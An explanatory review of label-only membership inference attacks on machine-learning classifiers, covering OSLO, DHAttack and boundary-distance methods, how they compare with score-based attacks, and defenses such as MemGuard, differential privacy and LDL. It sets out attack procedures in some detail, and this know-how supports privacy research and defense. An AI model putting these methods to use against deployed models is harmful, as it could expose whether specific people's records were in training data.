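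OSLO adjusts how much it alters each image. For CIFAR-10, the attacker trains 12 local models on 25,000 images from the same population as the target model's data. The attacker uses three of them to determine how to alter the candidate image and the other nine to determine when to stop. The attacker increases the alteration until the nine models' confidence in the correct label falls below a chosen level, such as 1%, then submits the altered image to the target. The alteration is large enough to make models that weren't trained on the original mislabel it, so if the target still gives the correct label, it was probably trained on the image.

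An experiment without the nine stopping models isolates the effect of this adjustment. When every image received the same maximum change of 8/255 per pixel value, the attack flagged 20.1% of members and 13% of non-members. Doubling the maximum reduced these rates to 2.3% and 1.4%, so the attack flagged fewer images but was hardly more reliable. With the stopping models and a 1% confidence level, it flagged 7.8% of members and only 0.9% of non-members. However, to use the stopping models, the attacker needs a large dataset like the target's, which the boundary attack was meant to avoid.

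### DHAttack: comparing a record with itself

Li and colleagues still use boundary distance as the signal, but change how they measure and compare it. Their DHAttack moves every image towards the same all-white image, in 30 equal steps by default. The distance is the number of steps before the label changes, so the attack doesn't search for the nearest boundary. White works well because it lies outside the normal range of photographs, and almost every image changes label on the way.

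To estimate a non-member's distance, the attacker labels 20,000 reference images with the target model and trains 256 shadow models on them, leaving out the candidate. The attacker then measures the candidate's distance on each shadow model and fits a normal distribution to the results. The membership score is the share of that distribution below the candidate's distance on the target. If an image takes 12 steps on average on the shadow models, with a standard deviation of 3, and 18 on the target, its score is 0.98. An easier image that averages 25 steps on the shadow models and takes 25 on the target scores 0.5, even though it lies farther from the boundary.

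The results on CIFAR-10 show a clear gain at low false positive rates. Each cell gives the best result and the number of queries per record.

| Target network | Members found at 0.1% false positives: 2021 boundary attack | DHAttack | AUC: 2021 boundary attack | AUC: DHAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.19% (21,000) | 1.56% (30) | 0.726 | 0.719 |
| ResNet-56 | 0.17% (700) | 2.58% (50) | 0.605 | 0.752 |
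| MobileNetV2 | 0.17% (15,000) | 2.93% (50) | 0.561 | 0.750 |

On MobileNetV2, 5 to 30 queries were enough for a more than tenfold improvement over every earlier attack tested. The AUC comparison is less trustworthy. Li and colleagues say that Choquette-Choo and colleagues' version of the boundary attack differs from the 2021 attack only in how it sets the threshold, which cannot affect an AUC. That version scored 0.694 on ResNet-56 and 0.702 on MobileNetV2, so something else must explain the 2021 attack's low scores on those two networks.

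DHAttack still misses at least about 97% of members at this false positive rate, even though the targets were overfitted by 24 to 33 percentage points. On a traffic-sign model overfitted by only 7 points, it found 0.16% of members, compared with 0.12% for the best earlier attack. Its advantage is also small outside images. On a dataset of news texts, it found 0.33% of members, while Choquette-Choo and colleagues' version found 0.32% and had the higher AUC. Li and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of choosing a suitable fixed point for such data.

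DHAttack's low query count excludes the 20,000 queries used to label the reference images. With those included, it uses fewer queries than a boundary attack that makes 2,500 per record only if the attacker tests at least nine records. The attacker can skip the labelling and use the images' true labels, which reduces the share of members found on VGG-16 from 1.56% to 1.38%. Using reference images from a different source reduces it to 0.86%. With a single shadow model it falls to 0.32%, so most of the gain depends on training many models.

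### Use as a baseline in 2026

Researchers now use boundary distance as a baseline for other attacks. Sanjaya and Mishra (2026), in *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning*, infer membership from a chip's power consumption while it runs a model, without even seeing the label. Their label-only baseline follows DHAttack and uses 256 reference models. The power attack had a higher AUC than this baseline in 11 of 16 combinations of model, dataset and chip.

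On four of the eight target models, that label-only baseline scored lower than the gap attack's formula predicts for the gap attack, given the reported training and test accuracies. For a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, for example, the baseline's AUC was 0.729, while the formula gives 0.757. The gap attack needs one query and no reference models.

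## Comparison with score-based attacks and tests of defenses

To see how much an attacker loses without confidence scores, Li and Zhang compared their attacks with a score-based one from *ML-Leaks* (2018), which Yang Zhang also co-wrote, with Salem and others. Salem and colleagues had shown that membership inference doesn't require several shadow models, the target's architecture, or data from the same distribution. Li and Zhang's version works like Shokri and colleagues' attack but uses a single shadow model, trained on half of the shadow dataset with the true labels.

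These are the AUCs for the undefended M-2 targets, trained on 1,500 CIFAR-10 images and 250 Face images:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Face |
|---|---|---|
| Score-based attack | 0.8655 | 0.755 |
| Gap attack | 0.705 | 0.665 |
| Transfer attack | 0.7497 | 0.6664 |
| Boundary attack | 0.8747 | 0.8617 |

The boundary attack has the highest AUC on both datasets, but its lead of 0.009 on CIFAR-10 could be due to chance. With at most 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members in the test, each AUC has a standard error of about 0.008. The lead of 0.107 on Face is probably real, even though that test had at most 100 of each.

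### How an attack without scores can do better

Anyone who sees the confidence scores can also work out the label, so with the same queries, the best possible score-based attack does at least as well as the best label-only attack. The boundary attack outperformed the score-based attack in the comparison because that score-based attack was not the strongest possible.

One reason is that the score-based attack used one query per image, while HopSkipJump used up to 15,000 and collected labels from many points around the image. An attacker with access to scores could also query altered images, and would learn more from each answer.

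Another reason may be that the score-based attack didn't use the true label. Choquette-Choo and colleagues list the attack of Salem and colleagues as one that doesn't need it. If Li and Zhang's version also ignored the true label, a confident mistake would have looked like a sign of membership. Mistakes were common, because the gap attack's AUC of 0.705 implies that M-2 mislabelled at least 41% of non-members on CIFAR-10. The boundary attack gives every mislabelled image a distance of 0, so it ranks these images as the least likely members.

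Li and Zhang say the comparison is unfair because their attacks use only the label. But the score-based attack also had disadvantages, so the result doesn't show that scores add nothing to an attack.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues expected label-only attacks to match score-based ones but not usually to beat them, and their results largely fit that expectation. The table gives attack accuracy in percent. The label-only attack is the boundary attack for the two image datasets, CIFAR-100 and MNIST (handwritten digits), and the random-noise attack for the other four.

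| Dataset | Score-based attack | Label-only attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 88.1 | 88.0 |
| MNIST | 55.7 | 57.8 |
| Location | 92.6 | 89.2 |
| Purchase | 86.1 | 87.4 |
| Texas | 84.0 | 80.3 |
| Adult | 59.9 | 58.7 |

They did better on CIFAR-100, reaching 89.2%, by measuring the boundary distance of shifted copies of each image as well as of the image itself. They didn't test the equivalent score-based attack, though they expected it to do about as well.

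### MemGuard and confidence masking

MemGuard is a defense that adds noise to a model's confidence scores. Jia, Salem and colleagues (2019), including Zhang, presented it as the first defense with a formal limit on how much it distorts the scores.

The defender first trains a membership classifier as a stand-in for the attacker's. When a query arrives, the defender looks for noise that makes this classifier predict membership incorrectly, and adds the noise to the scores with a calculated probability. The altered scores must lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the class with the highest score must stay the same. For example, scores of 0.80 for "cat", 0.15 for "dog" and 0.05 for "fox" might become 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, which makes the model look much less confident but keeps "cat" as its answer.

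If h is the original model and h′ is the defended one, the last condition says that for every input x

argmax h(x) = argmax h′(x)

where argmax picks the class with the highest score. With the same random choices, a label-only attack receives the same labels from h′ as from h and reaches the same verdict, so MemGuard cannot affect it.

Li and Zhang's results fit this argument. MemGuard reduced the score-based attack's AUC from 0.8655 to 0.5151 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.755 to 0.513 on Face, close to guessing. The AUCs of the gap, transfer and boundary attacks stayed the same to the last reported digit. HopSkipJump and shadow-model training both involve chance, so Li and Zhang probably reused their results from the undefended models or fixed the random choices. Either would be legitimate, because the labels are the same with and without MemGuard.

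Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested a stronger version of MemGuard that can change the scores in any way that preserves the label. It reduced the score-based attack to 50.0% accuracy on MNIST and all four non-image datasets, and again left the label-only attacks unaffected. They explain that MemGuard had looked so effective because its designers had tested it against attacks that were tuned on undefended models and rely on high confidence. An attacker who knows about the defense can ignore the scores and use the label.

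They therefore suggest a simple check for confidence masking. If a score-based attack does much worse than the gap attack on a defended model, the defense has hidden the leak from that attack without removing it. MemGuard fails this check on CIFAR-10, where the score-based attack's AUC of 0.5151 is far below the gap attack's 0.705.

Returning only labels is still listed as a defense. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) includes it among ways of masking a model's output, and the only remaining leak it mentions is in models that return their few highest scores.

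### Li and Zhang's tests of other defenses

A defense has to change the labels to affect a label-only attack, which usually means changing how the model learns. Li and Zhang tested six such defenses on M-2 with CIFAR-10, training three models for each:

- L1 and L2 penalties discourage large weights, which makes it harder for the model to memorize individual images.
- Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training.
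- Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images.
- Adversarial regularization trains the model against a membership classifier, so that the model learns to give accurate answers that also fool the classifier.
- Differentially private training limits each record's influence on the model and adds random noise to the updates.

Only three of the defenses clearly reduced leakage, each at its strongest setting:

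| Defense | Settings tested | Setting that reduced leakage |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 0.0001, 0.001, 0.005 | 0.005 |
| L2 penalty | 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Differentially private training (noise level) | 0.1, 0.5, 1.1 | 1.1 |

Li and Zhang report that all three settings made the model significantly less accurate. The undefended M-2 was already weak, with a test accuracy of at most 59%.

Data augmentation reduced overfitting but not leakage. Li and Zhang's explanation is that the model memorizes the altered copies along with the originals.

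### Noise levels and privacy budgets

Li and Zhang give noise levels for differentially private training but no privacy budget, which measures how strong the privacy guarantee is. The budget is usually written ε, but they use ε for the mean of the noise, which they set to 0.

Roughly, a budget of ε means that adding or removing one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, with a small allowance, δ, for exceptions. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, and at ε = 8 about 3,000. The budget depends on the noise level, the number of training steps and the share of the data each step uses. Li and Zhang's results therefore show that a certain amount of noise helped in one experiment, but not what guarantee it gave.

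Choquette-Choo and colleagues report privacy budgets between 10 and 250. To match the accuracy of undefended models, they needed budgets above 100, which they describe as mostly meaningless. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) cite a best CIFAR-10 accuracy of only 60% under a strong guarantee, with a budget of about 1. They say that exceeding 80% took a budget of about 8. Without privacy protection, the best models exceed 99%.

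### What Choquette-Choo and colleagues found

Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested their defenses mainly on CIFAR-10 models trained on 2,500 images. Adversarial regularization brought the score-based attack to within 3 percentage points of random guessing. The label-only attacks did much better because the defense barely reduced the gap between training and test accuracy, though it did hold them to within 3 points of the gap attack. The defended model's test accuracy was between 20% and 45%, depending on the strength of the defense, while an undefended model in their augmentation experiments reached 49.7%.

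Their results on data augmentation are more complicated than Li and Zhang's. Training models on images shifted by a few pixels raised test accuracy from 49.7% to 58.7% and made both the score-based attack and the boundary attack less accurate. But it made a third attack more accurate. The attacker queries shifted copies of the candidate image and checks which ones the model labels correctly, which works better here because a model trained on those same copies tends to label them correctly.

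This experiment was close to a worst case, because the model saw every possible shift in each pass over the data and the attacker tested the same shifts. The attack works less well if the attacker misjudges the size of the shifts. However, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found the same pattern with a larger network and a standard training method that uses random shifts, where the augmentation attack matched or beat the score-based attack.

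The best trade-off between privacy and accuracy came from transfer learning, in which a model learns general features from one dataset before training on another. Li and Zhang trained a model on CIFAR-100 and then adapted it to CIFAR-10. When they retrained only the last layer, no attack did better than the gap attack. Retraining the whole network gave higher accuracy but leaked more. Combining transfer learning with differentially private training reduced leakage with very little loss of accuracy. This approach needs suitable data that isn't private, which may be hard to find for something like rare medical scans.

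Li and Zhang also attacked unusual records separately, since a defense can work well on average and still expose a few people. They chose the 2% of images with the fewest close neighbours in the features a model had learned. Targeting these images made the attacks more precise, except against models trained with strong L2 penalties or differential privacy.

The two 2021 papers therefore agree that confidence masking fails, and that strong L2 penalties and differentially private training work but cost accuracy. They differ on three other defenses:

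| Defense | Li and Zhang | Choquette-Choo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial regularization | attacks still succeed | limits attacks to slightly above the gap attack |
| Data augmentation | does not reduce leakage | weakens the boundary attack but strengthens another |
| Dropout | attacks still succeed | the better choice when transfer learning is unavailable |

The disagreement over dropout is smaller than it looks. Choquette-Choo and colleagues recommend dropout for its balance of accuracy and privacy, but they also found that even the gap attack was still at least 60% accurate against most forms of regularization.

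### Defenses tested in 2025 and 2026

Li and colleagues tested three defenses on a CIFAR-10 model against label-only attacks, including the 2021 boundary attack and their own DHAttack. One defense, MixupMMD, trains the model in a way that narrows the gap between training and test accuracy. Another, LDL, is designed for label-only access. It averages the model's scores over many points near the input and returns the resulting label, which makes the decision boundary harder for the attacker to measure.

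| Defense | AUC: 2021 boundary attack | AUC: DHAttack | Members DHAttack found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.721 | 0.719 | 1.56% |
| MixupMMD | 0.545 | 0.564 | 0.22% |
| Differentially private training | 0.501 | 0.538 | 0.20% |
| LDL | 0.608 | 0.620 | 0.54% |

Under LDL, both attacks have an AUC of about 0.62, which is what the gap attack's formula predicts for the undefended model. This makes sense if LDL hides the boundary distance but the model still mislabels more non-members than members. LDL weakens DHAttack less at low false positive rates because DHAttack counts steps along a fixed line, and LDL can shift that count by only a few steps.

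Differentially private training reduced the attacks to little better than guessing, which is surprising because the privacy budget of 1,523 was far too large for a meaningful guarantee. The model's test accuracy fell from 75.6% to 58.1%. This drop came from limiting each record's influence, which reduced accuracy to 57.5% even without added noise. Without the noise, however, DHAttack still had an AUC of 0.706. Differential privacy also worked best against LoMime, while Oksuz and colleagues found that dropout did little against it.

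A differential privacy guarantee has to cover every possible attack, so it may allow for much more leakage than known attacks achieve. Modi and colleagues try to reduce what known attacks can detect by filtering out the most unusual training records during differentially private training. They use the model to score how unusual each record is, and they prove that the filtering leaves the guarantee intact.

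To test the filtering method, Modi and colleagues planted a record, typically a mislabelled or out-of-place image, and tried to detect whether it had been in the training data. Their tests included a label-only attack. Across a broad set of tests, the measured leakage fell to nearly zero with a negligible loss of accuracy. But planted records are unusual by design, which makes them easy to filter out, so the result may be weaker evidence about ordinary members. Filtering can also remove people from small minority groups, though Modi and colleagues found this effect mild when the groups were large enough or the filter removed few records. They also stress that their measure covers only current attacks and is not a security guarantee.

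### Models that are not overfitted

Most of these experiments used overfitted models, which are easier to attack. In March 2026, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer asked in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* whether such attacks threaten realistic models. They reviewed 13 influential attacks that use losses or confidence scores, in 61 combinations of attack and dataset. The totals in the table vary because many papers left out the necessary figures.

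| Condition | Met by |
|---|---|
| The gap between training and test accuracy is at most 10 points | 10 of 37 combinations |
| Test accuracy is within 5% of the best known result | 12 of 50 combinations |
| At least 95% of flagged records are members, if 10% of candidates are | 16 of 61 combinations |
| The attack's computing cost is low or moderate | 5 of 13 attacks |

No attack met all four conditions on any dataset. Jebreel and colleagues conclude that membership inference is a weak threat under realistic conditions, and that defenses such as differential privacy often reduce accuracy more than the risk justifies. They prefer ordinary methods for reducing overfitting.

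Their reliability condition is useful for judging label-only attacks, which they didn't review. If a share p of the candidates are members, the precision of an attack is

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. With p = 10% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, an attack has to find about 17% of members to reach 95% precision. OSLO's 6.7% on CIFAR-100 gives a precision of 88%. DHAttack's best CIFAR-10 result in the earlier comparison, 2.93%, gives 77%, and the 2021 boundary attack's best, 0.19%, gives only 17%. All three fall short, even though their targets were overfitted. On a traffic-sign model with a gap of 8 points, Li and colleagues found 0.68% of members with DHAttack, which corresponds to a precision of 43%.

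However, a small gap between training and test accuracy doesn't protect every record. RMIA, a score-based attack in the review, identified 2.13% of the members of a CIFAR-10 model with no false positives, though the model's gap was only 7.5 points. Jebreel and colleagues still count this as a failure, because the model's 92.4% test accuracy was too far below the record of 99.5% and the attack needed a lot of computation. Those are reasons to doubt that the attack is practical today, but they don't make its findings about those members less reliable.

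Jebreel and colleagues also argue that membership rarely reveals a private fact with certainty. Unless a dataset covers a whole population, the record could belong to someone else who shares the details the attacker knows. If it does cover everyone, membership is no secret. This argument is convincing when the attacker knows only someone's age and postcode, but weaker when the attacker has the person's exact medical scan and everyone in the dataset has cancer. Jebreel and colleagues accept that revealing membership in such a dataset can violate privacy.
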